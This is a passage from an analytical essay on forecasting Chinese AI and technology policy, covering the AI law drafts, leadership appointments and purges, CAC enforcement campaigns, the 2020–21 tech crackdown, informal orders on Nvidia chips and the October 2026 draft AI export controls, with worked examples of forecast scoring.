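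NPC Observer chose candidates from the named projects in Category I, looking for laws that the full congress had written itself or that were important enough for it to pass. This method could not have worked for the AI law because the five-year plan had no named project for it.

### Scholars' drafts as evidence

Anyone searching for China's AI law will find several complete texts. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law in August 2023, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2023) correctly labels an unofficial scholars' draft. Another group, including Zhang, released its own version on 16 March 2024, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. A research centre at Georgetown University introduced its English translation of this text, Zhang and Yang's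 *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China*, as "a preliminary draft of China's proposed AI Law". That wording could easily mislead readers, since the drafters were law professors and the government had not adopted their text.

Zhejiang University's draft came out in October 2026, and the university released version 2.0 on 7 November. According to a Chinese press report that Cowhig translated, the new version concentrates on AI agents. Users would have to be able to set an agent's task, its powers and how long those powers last, and the agent could not widen them by reinterpreting the task. An agent asked only to compare prices at two restaurants could not order or pay. Version 2.0 came out four days after Wang's promise, but the first version had appeared before it.

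These drafts are weak evidence of when a law will come. Scholars published them in 2023 and 2024, when the State Council had the law on its list, and again in 2026, when it did not. No law had followed the early drafts by November 2026. Professors also have their own reasons to write model laws, such as attention and perhaps influence. The likelihood ratio is therefore probably close to 1.

The contents of these drafts deserve more weight, because officials borrow from outsiders, as the CAC did with Tencent's term "deep synthesis". A clause that appears in several rival drafts is a reasonable candidate for the official text. But the drafters disagree about a lot. When a Beijing journal printed a symposium by Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan and colleagues (2024), its editors wrote that most scholars now wanted faster legislation but still disputed the law's aims, structure and specific rules.

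An article by someone inside the legislature is better evidence than a university's draft. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (April 2026) reported on an article by Wang Hongyu, a division chief in the NPCSC's legislative affairs commission, who had updated a 2024 speech with new priorities. The commission helps prepare bills for the NPCSC, but a division chief does not decide when they reach lawmakers.

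### Vietnam's faster law

Vietnam, also a one-party communist state, passed an AI law on 10 December 2025, less than a year after the first strong signal. That signal was a Politburo resolution in December 2024 that made science, technology and digital transformation a national priority. In June 2025 the National Assembly passed a law on the digital technology industry with provisions on AI. That autumn the Ministry of Science and Technology published a separate draft AI law, and the government submitted it to the assembly's October to December session.

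Party resolutions alone gave little reason to predict a separate AI law, because the June law could have been the whole response to them. The ministry's draft was much stronger evidence, since it named a bill and came from the body responsible for writing it. But outsiders had only about three months to act on it.

Vietnam is a poor source of base rates for China. Malesky (2020), in *Enhancing the Literature on Authoritarian Regimes*, discusses three comparative studies that found clear differences in how the two countries choose leaders and make laws. Vietnam's assembly passed about 50 laws in the session that adopted the AI law, whereas China's legislature, by Zhao's count, adopted six new laws and 14 amendments in a year. A forecaster who had applied China's rate of about 30 percent for Category II projects to Vietnam's AI law would have received a Brier score of 0.49.

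The order of events is still a useful guide for China. The Chinese leadership has issued general calls for legislation and lawmakers have amended an existing statute, but no ministry has published a draft AI law. If one did, or if the NPCSC announced a first review, forecasters would have good reason to sharply raise their estimates that a law will pass. They would probably also have more time before passage than in Vietnam, because a new Chinese law usually spends at least six months before the legislature.

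## Appointments, purges and reorganised agencies

Because no Chinese ministry has published a draft AI law, some forecasters look instead at the officials who would write one and the leaders above them. A forecast of this kind makes two separate inferences. The first is who will get a post, and the second is what that person will do in it. They combine as

P(policy) = P(A) × P(policy | A) + P(not A) × P(policy | not A),

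where A means that a particular official gets the post and P(policy | A) is the probability of the policy if that happens.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official has a 60 percent chance of becoming a minister, and that a rule is 50 percent likely under that minister and 40 percent likely under anyone else. The forecast for the rule is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 46 percent. Learning that the official got the job would raise it only to 50 percent. Even a perfect forecast of appointments adds little to a forecast of policy if the candidates would do much the same thing.

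### Who gets promoted

The simplest method relies on rules of age and rank. From 2002, Chinese leaders aged 68 or over normally retired at the party congress, held every five years, while those aged 67 or younger could stay. The Party never published this convention, known as "seven up, eight down", and outsiders worked it out from the results.

Another method is to look for ties between officials, such as having worked in the same province. Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012), in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party*, tested it against the theory that Beijing promotes provincial leaders whose economies grow fastest, using a database they built of Central Committee members' careers. The Party lists the committee's full members by the number of strokes in their surnames, which hides their standing, but lists the non-voting alternates by the votes they received. Shih and colleagues used this partial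 ranking to estimate what raised an official's rank. They found no evidence that fast growth did so at any congress since the economic reforms began. Education, the revenue a province collected and ties to top leaders all helped.

The finding applies to top officials. *Are Factions Self-Enforcing Contracts* (2016) notes that the evidence linking growth to promotion is stronger for lower officials, though good growth does not always get them promoted.

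Later studies applied machine learning to the same kind of data. In *Machine learning applications to authoritarian selections*, the political scientist Jonghyuk Lee used 251 characteristics of 18,179 officials from 1982 to 2020, and the predictions were about 20 percent more accurate than those of a conventional model. Lee also found that Xi Jinping's choices for central posts departed from past patterns, while his choices for the provinces did not. An earlier forecast, for the 2017 congress, used a model trained only on the congresses of 1992 to 2012. China Focus' *Xi Jinping will Break the Previous Pattern of Political Selection* presented its list as what past practice would produce, not as a prediction of the actual outcome.

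### The line-up of October 2022

Four months before the 2022 congress, Lee (2022), in *Machine Learning Predictions on the 20th Politburo Standing Committee*, estimated the probability of promotion for each of nine members of the Politburo, the body of about 25 leaders from which the Standing Committee is drawn. He assumed the age convention would hold, and trained one version of the model on promotions under Xi and another on those under Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao.

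| Candidate | Known follower of Xi | Xi-era model | Jiang–Hu model | Joined the Standing Committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li Xi | Yes | 29% | 4% | Yes |
| Li Qiang | Yes | 25% | 5% | Yes |
| Chen Min'er | Yes | 12% | 3% | No |
| Cai Qi | Yes | 11% | 4% | Yes |
| Huang Kunming | Yes | 6% | 30% | No |
| Hu Chunhua | No | 4% | 34% | No |
| Ding Xuexiang | Yes | 3% | 7% | Yes |
| Li Hongzhong | No | 1% | 28% | No |
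| Chen Quanguo | No | 0.5% | 20% | No |

Three of the Xi-era model's top four joined the committee, and none of the Jiang–Hu model's did. A standard measure of such rankings, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing scores 0.5. The Xi-era model ordered 16 of the table's 20 such pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.80. The Jiang–Hu model ordered four correctly, for an AUC of 0.20, so it usually ranked successes below failures.

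Before the congress, Lee had reported an AUC of about 0.72 for the Xi-era model. That figure came from cross-validation, which trains a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest. All the data came from the 2012 congress, so the test could not show whether the pattern would last until 2022. It did last, but the model added little to what outsiders already knew. Picking Xi's six known followers, without ranking them, would also have given an AUC of 0.80.

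Lee thought the model's advantage was that it could rank those followers. Among the six, it ordered five of eight pairs correctly, while guessing would get four on average. The model ranked Li Xi highest, but he became the committee's seventh-ranked member, while Li Qiang became the second-ranked.

The probabilities themselves were too low to use as forecasts. They add up to 0.9 of a seat, but four seats opened, so the Brier score is 0.31, worse than giving every candidate 50 percent. Lee offered them mainly as a measure of relative prospects. The age convention alone implied two vacancies if Xi stayed. Scaling the probabilities up to fill two seats improves the score to 0.21, compared with 0.30 for giving all nine candidates an equal chance at those seats.

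The consultancy SinoInsider forecast the whole line-up. Its *How We Fared* (2022) lists five correct names out of seven on the Standing Committee, 16 of 24 on the Politburo and 160 of 205 on the Central Committee. These results are for a list called "Normal General Secretary Version 1", which suggests there were others, and counting only one of several lists can make a forecaster look more accurate.

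Getting five of seven right is also less impressive than it sounds. Predicting an unchanged committee would have got three names right, and keeping Xi and the four other members under 68, then adding Lee's two favourites, would have got five. The Central Committee result is harder to match by luck because it covers so many names, although many of those seats go to whoever holds particular jobs.

Some leaders served past the conventional retirement age, and others left before reaching it. Xi stayed at 69, General Zhang Youxia kept a Politburo seat at 72, and Wang Yi, the foreign minister, joined the Politburo at 69. Li Keqiang and Wang Yang left the Standing Committee at 67, although the age convention would have let them stay. Hu Chunhua, whom many outsiders had expected to become premier, lost his Politburo seat at 59. Li Qiang became premier instead, the first since Zhou Enlai who had never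 been a vice premier.

### Moscow in November 1982

Soviet successions gave outsiders far fewer cases to learn from. Leonid Brezhnev died on 10 November 1982. The next day Moscow announced that Yuri Andropov would chair the funeral commission, and on 12 November the Central Committee made him general secretary. Analysts had already noticed that in May he left the KGB, which he had run for 15 years, for the party secretariat, a more usual base for a future leader.

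The funeral rule worked again in 1984 and 1985, when Konstantin Chernenko and Mikhail Gorbachev chaired the commissions and then became leader. It had been less reliable in earlier successions. Felix Dzerzhinsky chaired Lenin's commission in 1924 but never led the party. Nikita Khrushchev chaired Stalin's in 1953, but Georgy Malenkov looked like the heir at first, and Khrushchev needed about two years to defeat him. Even in the three clear successes, the signal came only a day or so before the official announcement.

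Outsiders did much worse at predicting what Andropov would do. Some Western newspapers described him as a lover of jazz and Western novels, and perhaps a secret liberal. Within months Soviet police were searching shops and bathhouses for people who should have been at work. Andropov did allow some small economic experiments, but his KGB career was a better guide to his policies than reports of his tastes.

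### From people to policy

Nobody seems to have tested the second inference as systematically as Lee tested the first, so the evidence consists of individual cases. The best supporting case is Wan Li, who let peasants in Anhui province farm their own plots in the late 1970s, when national policy still favoured collective farming. In 1980 he became the vice premier responsible for agriculture, and within about three years family farming had spread across most of China. Wan already had a record on family farming, and his new job gave him power over farm policy.

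Appointments can mislead forecasters, as Li Qiang's promotion did in 2022. As party chief of Shanghai he had overseen a harsh two-month lockdown that spring, and many observers took his promotion as a sign that Beijing would keep its zero-COVID policy. The government dropped most of the controls on 7 December, 45 days after the new leadership line-up appeared. A forecaster who had given an 80 percent chance that the main controls would last into 2023 would have had a Brier score of 0.64. Li had been carrying out national policy in Shanghai, so his record there was weak evidence of what he would do with more freedom.

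Purges are harder to interpret because the Party usually announces them as corruption cases. In July 2022 investigators detained Ding Wenwu, who ran the state's main fund for the chip industry. In May 2024 the government set up a third round of the fund with 344 billion yuan, its largest yet, although outsiders could reasonably have expected Beijing to lose faith in such subsidies after the detention. The CAC's first director, Lu Wei, came under investigation in 2017 and went to prison for bribery, but online censorship did not loosen.

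One reason may be that members of a faction need not agree on policy. *Factions of different stripes* defines a faction as ties between a patron and clients that aim to maximise the patron's power. By that definition, removing a faction changes who holds power but may not change policy. Purges do help predict careers. *Are Factions Self-Enforcing Contracts* found that when a patron left the political elite, the clients became less likely to be promoted or to keep their jobs.

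China's military purges of 2025–26 were unusually large. In October 2025 the Party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a member of the Politburo, and in January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia. Some commentators thought the disrupted command made an attack on Taiwan less likely, while others thought an attack was more likely because Xi had removed a general experienced enough to advise against it. If a purge is about as likely before a war as when no war follows, its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it should barely change a forecast.

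The evidence about military AI is limited. Liu Guozhi, who led the armed forces' science and technology commission from 2016 to 2021, lost his place on the Chinese Academy of Sciences' list of members in March 2026. The commission's local groups look for commercial inventions that the military could use. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds signs in public records that these groups kept working through the purges. This suggests the routine work survived, but it can't show whether the leadership changed its priorities.

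### New bodies and an unchanged director

In March 2023 the Party revived the Central Science and Technology Commission and made the Ministry of Science and Technology its office. Many outsiders concluded, broadly correctly, that the Party was taking direct charge of technology strategy, largely in response to American limits on chip exports. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan describes a consolidation under Ding Xuexiang, the Standing Committee member who chairs the commission, with the ministry concentrating on strategy, funding and reform.

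But the new commission was a poor indicator of who would regulate AI. Nearly all the rules still came from the CAC, the NDRC and the ministries. The science ministry had led the early push for ethics reviews of sensitive research, but the industry ministry led work on the AI ethics rule.

The National Data Administration, created the same year under the NDRC, took over some of the CAC's power over data. Its purpose was to get companies and agencies to use and trade data, whereas the CAC had mostly restricted them. An outsider could therefore have forecast a looser data policy. The rules on sending data abroad did loosen in March 2024, but the CAC rather than the new agency made the change. The data market has been slower to develop. According to Asia Society, companies have resisted efforts to inventory their data.

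Sheehan suggests that the data agency's first director came from the CAC "perhaps as a political compromise". The director, Liu Liehong, had been a deputy head of the CAC, but he had since worked at the industry ministry and was running China Unicom, a state telecoms company, when appointed, so his CAC background is weak evidence of a bargain between the two agencies.

The CAC's leadership shows the limits of inferring policy from an official's biography. Zhuang Rongwen, its director since 2018, also holds a propaganda post, which fits the agency's early concentration on political content. Zhuang was still director when the CAC softened its generative AI rule in 2023, and when it turned to psychological harm, AI agents and cyberattacks over the past two years or so. Because the director stayed the same, Zhuang's background cannot explain these changes, though it may explain why the duty to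 uphold socialist values survived each revision.

The order of signatures on the 2023 generative AI rules was a better signal. It suggested that the NDRC was gaining influence, and Sheehan has since reported that the leadership quietly asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy after ChatGPT appeared. In 2025 the State Council publicly put the agency in charge of carrying out its AI+ plan.

### Who would face Scott Bessent

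In May 2026 Xi and President Trump agreed to start government talks on AI. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* noted that it was still unclear who would take part. The only precedent suggested the Foreign Ministry, whose North American department had led the Chinese side in 2024. Sheehan argued that if Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led for Washington, his "most logical counterpart" would be He Lifeng, the vice premier who handles economic talks with the United States. For the delegation itself, Sheehan thought the NDRC was a logical leader and the Foreign Ministry's arms control department was a strong possibility.

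On 20 September He Lifeng and Bessent met in New York for trade talks and also discussed AI, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported. The Commerce Ministry later named the two men as their sides' leads and, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), placed the dialogue under the existing trade mechanism. Sheehan was right about He, though the forecast was fairly easy because He and Bessent had already been negotiating on trade. Neither the NDRC nor the Foreign Ministry led, although He ran the NDRC until 2022 and a protégé runs it now.

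Reporters with inside sources predicted the timing well. Reuters, in AsiaOne's *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026), cited five people who expected talks in September, probably before Xi's visit to the United States later that month. One source also said Beijing wanted technical rather than political discussions. A vice premier at trade talks is an odd choice for technical discussions, unless specialists were to do the detailed work later.

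Asia Society had written in June that each government's choice of agency to lead the talks would signal how it understood the problem. By that reasoning, Beijing now sees AI safety as part of trade. A simpler explanation is that Washington chose Bessent, and He was the official who normally dealt with him. On 13 October Ding Xuexiang discussed AI development and governance with foreign executives, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026), so He was evidently not the only senior Chinese official speaking on AI. After the summit that followed the New York talks, Xinhua published *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), a brief report that mentions another round in November and a channel for AI incidents but does not name the lead agencies.

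A delegate's rank can have an equally ordinary cause. China sent a vice minister of science to the 2023 AI summit in Britain and a vice premier to the 2025 summit in Paris. Sheehan reports that Chinese leaders believed Britain had invited them at the last minute, while France invited them early and at leader level. This may explain the difference in rank, so the change doesn't necessarily show that the leadership had come to care more about AI diplomacy.

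### What the 2027 congress could test

The next party congress is due in autumn 2027. By that October, six of the seven members of the Standing Committee will be 68 or older, including Xi, who will be 74. Under a strict age convention, only Ding Xuexiang could stay. If several of the others remain, forecasters should stop using the convention for the top body, though it may still work for lower posts.

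Forecasters could test how well ties to Xi predict promotion more strictly than in 2022. Almost everyone near the top now has such ties, so a model would have to rank officials within Xi's own camp, which Lee's model barely managed to do. A fair test would require publishing a probability for every plausible candidate before the congress, with the probabilities adding up to the expected number of seats. The baseline should be a simple list based on current posts. Forecasters could also check a prediction based on *Factions of different stripes*, which found that retirement rules gave a general secretary more influence over which alternates became full Central Committee members in his first term than in later ones.

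Forecasters could first test whether appointments predict policy at the CAC. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, was born in 1961, so the agency may well have a new one around the time of the congress. Counting new rules would reveal little about the successor, because the CAC has led about one binding AI rule a year since 2021, and at that rate three or more would appear in a single year about 8 percent of the time by chance.

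The content of the rules would be more informative. Before the new director takes over, forecasters could estimate how likely the CAC is to publish, within 18 months, a draft rule requiring developers to test models for loss of human control. They would make one estimate for a successor from the propaganda system and another for a successor with a technical or security background. If the two estimates are nearly the same, the forecasters don't expect the appointment to tell them much about policy.

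## Enforcement campaigns and unpublished orders

The CAC can also change policy by choosing whom to punish, without drafting anything. It often does this through an enforcement campaign, a short, concentrated drive against one kind of violation that several agencies may run together.

### A campaign from start to finish

The CAC's 2025 drive against AI misuse followed the usual course. In February the agency put AI misuse on its published list of campaigns for the year. On 30 April it issued a notice for a three-month campaign in two phases, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China deployed special campaign “Clear and Bright”*. The first phase covered illegal AI applications and the identification of AI-generated content, according to China Daily's *China announces nationwide campaign against AI misuse*. The second covered people who used AI to impersonate others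 or to spread rumours and pornography. Local offices then inspected companies, and MLex's *Shanghai, Beijing crack down on AI misuse as part of nationwide campaign* (2025) reported inspections in Shanghai and Beijing by mid-June.

Officials publish totals and a few typical cases during a campaign. Jiang (2025) reported in *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products* that by 20 June they had dealt with more than 3,500 violations involving AI products and removed over 960,000 items. These totals are poor evidence of how strict a campaign is. TechNode (2025) had reported eight days earlier that Shanghai alone had removed more than 820,000 posts and taken down about 2,700 AI agents. If the figures were comparable, one city would account for 85 percent of the removals in the country. Local and national officials were probably counting different things, although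 Shanghai does have large content platforms.

Some campaigns lead to new rules, and others are repeated. On 30 April 2026, exactly a year after the first notice, the CAC announced a four-month successor. According to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026), it covered AI-made disinformation and harm to minors, but also distorted versions of classic literature and low-grade content that officials called "digital swill". A forecaster could have predicted the month of the second campaign from the date of the first. The new targets were harder to predict, and are better evidence of what worried officials in 2026.

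### What the published cases can show

A case can show which agency has more power than its rivals, as well as which problem worries leaders. In July 2021 the CAC, rather than the transport or securities regulator, led the case against DiDi. Eight days after opening it, the agency proposed requiring companies with data on more than a million users to pass its review before listing abroad, and the requirement became binding within about six months. Outsiders who took the case as a sign of the CAC's growing power over data were right.

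Enforcement cases also show how officials interpret vague wording. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment only from services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. In June 2025 Shanghai's internet regulator announced penalties against three companies that had resumed their services without approval after officials ordered them offline. According to Geopolitechs, the violations the regulator described included cloning a user's voice without consent and generating guides to exposing people's private information. Few of these services look like a threat to public order, so officials were evidently interpreting the requirement broadly.

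The newsletter called this the first published case of its kind against domestic AI firms, although a district office in Chongqing had announced a penalty against an AI writing website in 2024. Either way, the rules had been in force for many months before outsiders saw anyone punished under them. Another Chongqing district issued a formal warning to an AI chat site in December 2025, according to MLex's *Chinese AI platform penalized for cybersecurity lapses, illegal content* (2025). Published cases involve large companies less often. In April 2026, about eight months after the labelling rules took effect, the CAC announced penalties against three ByteDance products, CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina AI, for failing to label AI-generated content properly (TechNode, 2026).

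Agencies publish the cases they want other companies to learn from. Private warnings leave no public record, so a company's absence from the notices doesn't show that it complied. Outsiders also can't calculate a penalty rate, because they don't know how many similar services officials left alone. Shanghai had registered 82 large models and 87 applications when it punished the three companies, but those totals can't be used to calculate the rate because the three companies had failed to meet the registration requirements.

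### The technology crackdown of 2020–21

The largest recent test of such readings began in November 2020, when regulators stopped what would have been the biggest stock market listing ever, by Ant Group, the payments company Jack Ma founded. Ten days earlier, Ma had accused regulators of stifling innovation. The crackdown soon spread to other companies.

| Target | Earlier public sign | Action | Days between |
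|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Group | 31 October 2020: a State Council committee calls for closer oversight of financial technology | 3 November 2020: the Shanghai exchange suspends the listing | 3 |
| Alibaba | 10 November 2020: the market regulator publishes draft antitrust guidelines for internet platforms | 24 December 2020: the regulator opens an investigation | 44 |
| DiDi | None | 2 July 2021: the CAC opens a cybersecurity review | – |
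| Private tutoring | 6 March 2021: Xi calls disorder in the industry a stubborn ailment | 24 July 2021: Beijing bans for-profit tutoring in core school subjects | 140 |

Outsiders had the longest warning about tutoring, and it came from Xi himself. DiDi's investors had none, although reporters later learned that the CAC had privately suggested postponing the share sale. The best sign that the crackdown would spread came in December 2020, when the Politburo promised to prevent the "disorderly expansion of capital", a new phrase broad enough to cover almost any private industry.

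The table leaves out signs that were not followed by the expected policy. In October 2021, for example, the NPCSC authorised a trial of a property tax, which many people took as the next stage of a wider campaign against inequality, but the government never started the trial. Analysts could also dismiss a sign too quickly. In August 2021 a state-run newspaper published an article calling online games "spiritual opium", then withdrew it within hours. Anyone who decided that the attack was unauthorised would have been surprised four weeks later, when regulators limited children to three hours of online games a week.

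Share prices give a rough record of what investors expected. TAL Education, a large tutoring company, fell from about $90 a share in February 2021 to about $20 on 22 July, then to $6 the next day, when the text of the rules leaked. Investors had foreseen strict limits on tutoring but not the end of the business model. They also misjudged the crackdown's reach in April, when the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan. Alibaba's shares rose by more than 6 percent because investors thought the worst was over. This was roughly true for Alibaba, but the DiDi and tutoring cases followed within four months.

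Forecasts of when the crackdown would end had mixed results. Masayoshi Son, whose company SoftBank held large stakes in Alibaba and DiDi, suggested in August 2021 that things would be clearer in a year or two, which was about right. In March 2022 a committee under Vice Premier Liu He promised to finish the clean-up soon, and in July 2023 regulators fined Ant 7.12 billion yuan and announced that they had dealt with most of the problems. JPMorgan analysts called Chinese internet shares "uninvestable" for the next six to 12 months on 14 March 2022, two days before Liu's committee made its promise and an index of Chinese technology shares in Hong Kong rose 22 percent in a day. The index then fell to a new low in October, so the analysts' view of the shares proved more accurate than a forecast of continued crackdown would have.

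In each of the three largest cases against companies, a huge fine came near the end. Officials let DiDi sign up new users again six months after its July 2022 fine of 8 billion yuan, though outsiders could easily have read the fine as an escalation.

### Angela Zhang's cycle and its timing

The legal scholar Angela Zhang offers a general explanation, the "dynamic pyramid model", in her book *High Wire* (2024), which she discusses in Hendrix's *How China Regulates Tech* (2024). The model starts with hierarchy, in which agencies follow top leaders and go easy on companies while those leaders want growth. This produces volatility, because once leaders show displeasure, agencies compete to look zealous and enforcement goes too far. The result is fragility, as investors lose trust and the market becomes more dependent on the state. Zhang told Project Syndicate, in *Angela Huyue Zhang Says More*,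 that the crackdown, which cost companies more than $1 trillion in market value, had few if any benefits and seemed to have entrenched the largest firms.

In The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, Zhang describes repeated cycles of easing and tightening. The crackdown fits this pattern well, since it followed years of leniency and softened after markets collapsed. A smaller case from December 2023 also fits. The video game regulator published draft limits on players' spending, shares in the biggest game companies plunged, and about a month later the regulator removed the draft from its website.

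Both cases support the model's prediction that Beijing will retreat when harsh enforcement frightens investors. But officials took about a month to retreat over games and 16 months, from November 2020 to March 2022, to signal a retreat over platforms. A forecaster using the model could not have known which delay to expect. The model is even less useful for predicting when a crackdown will start, because top leaders can signal one at any time. Internet platforms had grown under light regulation for about a decade before their crackdown began.

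Zhang regards China's approach to AI as lax, which would make a later crackdown likely. Singer and Sheehan think Chinese AI companies probably face the heaviest compliance burden in the world. Both views could be partly right, because officials are strict about political content and relaxed about matters such as copyright. In the four years after ChatGPT appeared, there was no crackdown on AI comparable to the 2020–21 crackdown on technology companies. Adding one imaginary year with a crackdown and one without to this record gives a probability of 1/6, or about 17 percent, for the next year. Because the record is so short, the figure mostly reflects the imaginary years. The model is a reason to keep the estimate well above zero, but it gives no basis for different estimates for 2027 and 2028.

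### Companies' compliance as a signal

Companies talk to their regulators, so their actions can reveal more than a published rule. Alibaba and ByteDance disabled the persona features in their general chatbots when China's rules on AI companions took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Caixin Global's *China’s First AI Companion Rules to Curb Addiction, Protect Minors* (2026). The fines are too small to explain this, but regulators can also order a company to stop its service.

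The rules apply only to services that offer continuous emotional interaction, and the companies could have argued that a general chatbot with an optional personality does not. They may have expected officials to read the rules broadly, or officials may have told them in private that they would. The features may also have earned too little to justify the cost of age checks and crisis intervention, in which case their removal is weak evidence about policy.

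A forecaster can separate these explanations by watching what happens next. If the companies restore the features within a few months with the required safeguards, they probably only needed time to comply. If the features stay off while smaller companies offer similar ones undisturbed, cost is the more likely reason. Penalties against the smaller companies would suggest that the two large companies had correctly anticipated a broad reading.

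### Nvidia's chips and orders that nobody published

Some instructions to companies are never published. The best-documented ones concern chips from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI hardware. Outsiders have had to reconstruct these instructions from leaks, customs checks and Nvidia's financial reports.

In the summer of 2025, Washington agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weaker chip designed for China. In August, Chinese authorities sent companies notices discouraging its use, especially in government work, though sources told reporters that this was not an outright ban (Advisor Perspectives, 2025). On 17 September, the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told the largest technology companies to stop buying all of Nvidia's AI chips. The newspaper then dropped the word "all", and Bloomberg corrected its story, *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying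 Nvidia AI Chips* (2025), to match. Later that day, Bloomberg's sources confirmed in *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) that the order covered one model, the RTX Pro 6000D. In October, the Financial Times reported that customs officers were checking chip shipments at major ports.

In November, Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) provided a check on these reports. The company had sold only about $50 million of H20 chips in the quarter, compared with $4.6 billion in the quarter before Washington restricted them that April. A listed company faces legal penalties for misreporting its sales, so the collapse is well established. The cause is less certain, because Nvidia blamed both "geopolitical issues" and stronger Chinese competitors. Analysts generally thought Chinese companies still wanted the chips, which makes official pressure the more likely main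 cause.

Policy on the H200, a much more powerful chip, was harder to follow. In January 2026, after Washington had approved sales, sources told Reuters that Chinese customs agents had orders to keep the chip out and that officials had told companies not to buy it unless necessary. HotHardware's *China Allegedy Issues De Facto Ban On NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Imports* quoted one source who called the message "basically a ban". But about two weeks later, Reuters reported that Beijing had let ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent buy more than 400,000 of the chips, according to TRT World's *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026).

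Both reports may have been accurate when they appeared, but the approval did not lead quickly to imports. In late February an American official told Congress that, as far as he knew, no H200s had gone to China (Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia H200 Chips Have Not Been Shipped To China, US Official Says*). The next day, in Nvidia's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), the company's finance chief said it had earned nothing from the chips and did not know whether China would admit any. None had been delivered by the time Washington had cleared ten Chinese buyers, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. The first chips shipped in the quarter that ended on 26 July and made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's $89 billion in data-centre revenue, according to Stan's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026).

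Nvidia sold China another $2.4 billion of this generation of chips in the following quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Sales over the two quarters totaled less than $3.3 billion. At the price of about $27,000 a chip that Reuters reported in December 2025, that would be fewer than about 122,000 chips, under a third of the number Beijing had reportedly approved.

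A forecaster who read the January report of approval and gave an 80 percent chance of deliveries by the end of April would have had a Brier score of 0.64. With a deadline at the end of July, the same forecast would have scored 0.04. The leak was useful evidence of where policy was heading, but not of how long buyers, customs officers and American licensing officials would take.

### Limits on exporting China's best models

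Leaks in 2026 also suggested that Beijing wanted to keep some of its own technology at home. In May, Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed permission to travel abroad. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (Ghosh 2026, *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*).

According to a leak that Reuters reported on 7 July, the Commerce Ministry had been discussing limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI company Z.ai. The talks covered both closed models and open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Quartz (2026) repeated Reuters' warning that there was no timetable and that Beijing might not act. Fortune (2026) named "X.ai" instead of Z.ai, which could lead readers to think that Elon Musk's American company had taken part. Trivium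 China, in *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026), thought Beijing wanted the kind of control that Washington had over the strongest American models.

Later that month the Financial Times gave a narrower account, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. Officials were considering limits on downloading model weights and sending training data abroad, but foreign customers would keep their online access. However, heads of Chinese labs told visitors to a Shanghai AI conference that they faced no government pressure to close their models. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) offers three possible explanations for the discrepancy: the labs did not yet know, officials disagreed among themselves, or the planned restriction was narrower than a general move away from open models.

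On 16 October, 101 days after the Reuters report, two ministries published a draft for comment that would add 23 AI technologies to China's export control list. The draft fits the third explanation best.

| Subject | July leaks | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Online access from abroad | Reuters: possible limits. Financial Times: would continue | Exempt |
| Open-weight models | Possible limits on the most advanced | Technology already public is exempt; simpler licensing for open-source exports |
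| The strongest models | Possible limits, even on unreleased ones | Licences for exporting technology of models with 2 trillion parameters or more, or certain world-leading abilities |
| Data | Possible limits on sending training data abroad | Ban on exporting core technology of models trained on sensitive national data |

The details come from AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) and Chan's Associated Press report, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026). The leaks correctly identified the ministry in charge, the subject and the general direction. The Financial Times was more accurate than Reuters on scope, but it wrote later, and Reuters had described only what officials were discussing. The leaks came from companies' meetings about AI, so they were a poor guide to the rest of the package. According to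 Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft adds 14 technologies to the prohibited list and 26 to the restricted list, including some in solar power and biomedicine.

Forecasters should therefore write separate questions about whether a rule will appear and about what it will cover. Suppose someone had said on 8 July that there was a 60 percent chance of a draft on model exports being published by the end of the year. Their Brier score would have been 0.16, compared with 0.36 for the same forecast about a draft restricting online access. The consultation closed on 15 November, and officials may still change the draft's scope.

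### Undisclosed controls in Washington

A similar puzzle arose in the United States in June 2026, when President Trump signed an order setting up what the administration called a voluntary testing programme for the strongest AI models. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* pointed to Section 3(c), which disclaims any mandatory licensing, and concluded that the order had in effect ruled out an agency that would approve AI models as regulators approve medicines. It also noted that the order created a benchmark that a mandatory system would need. A writer whose work appears in Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had argued when Trump signed the order that it really set up compulsory approval.

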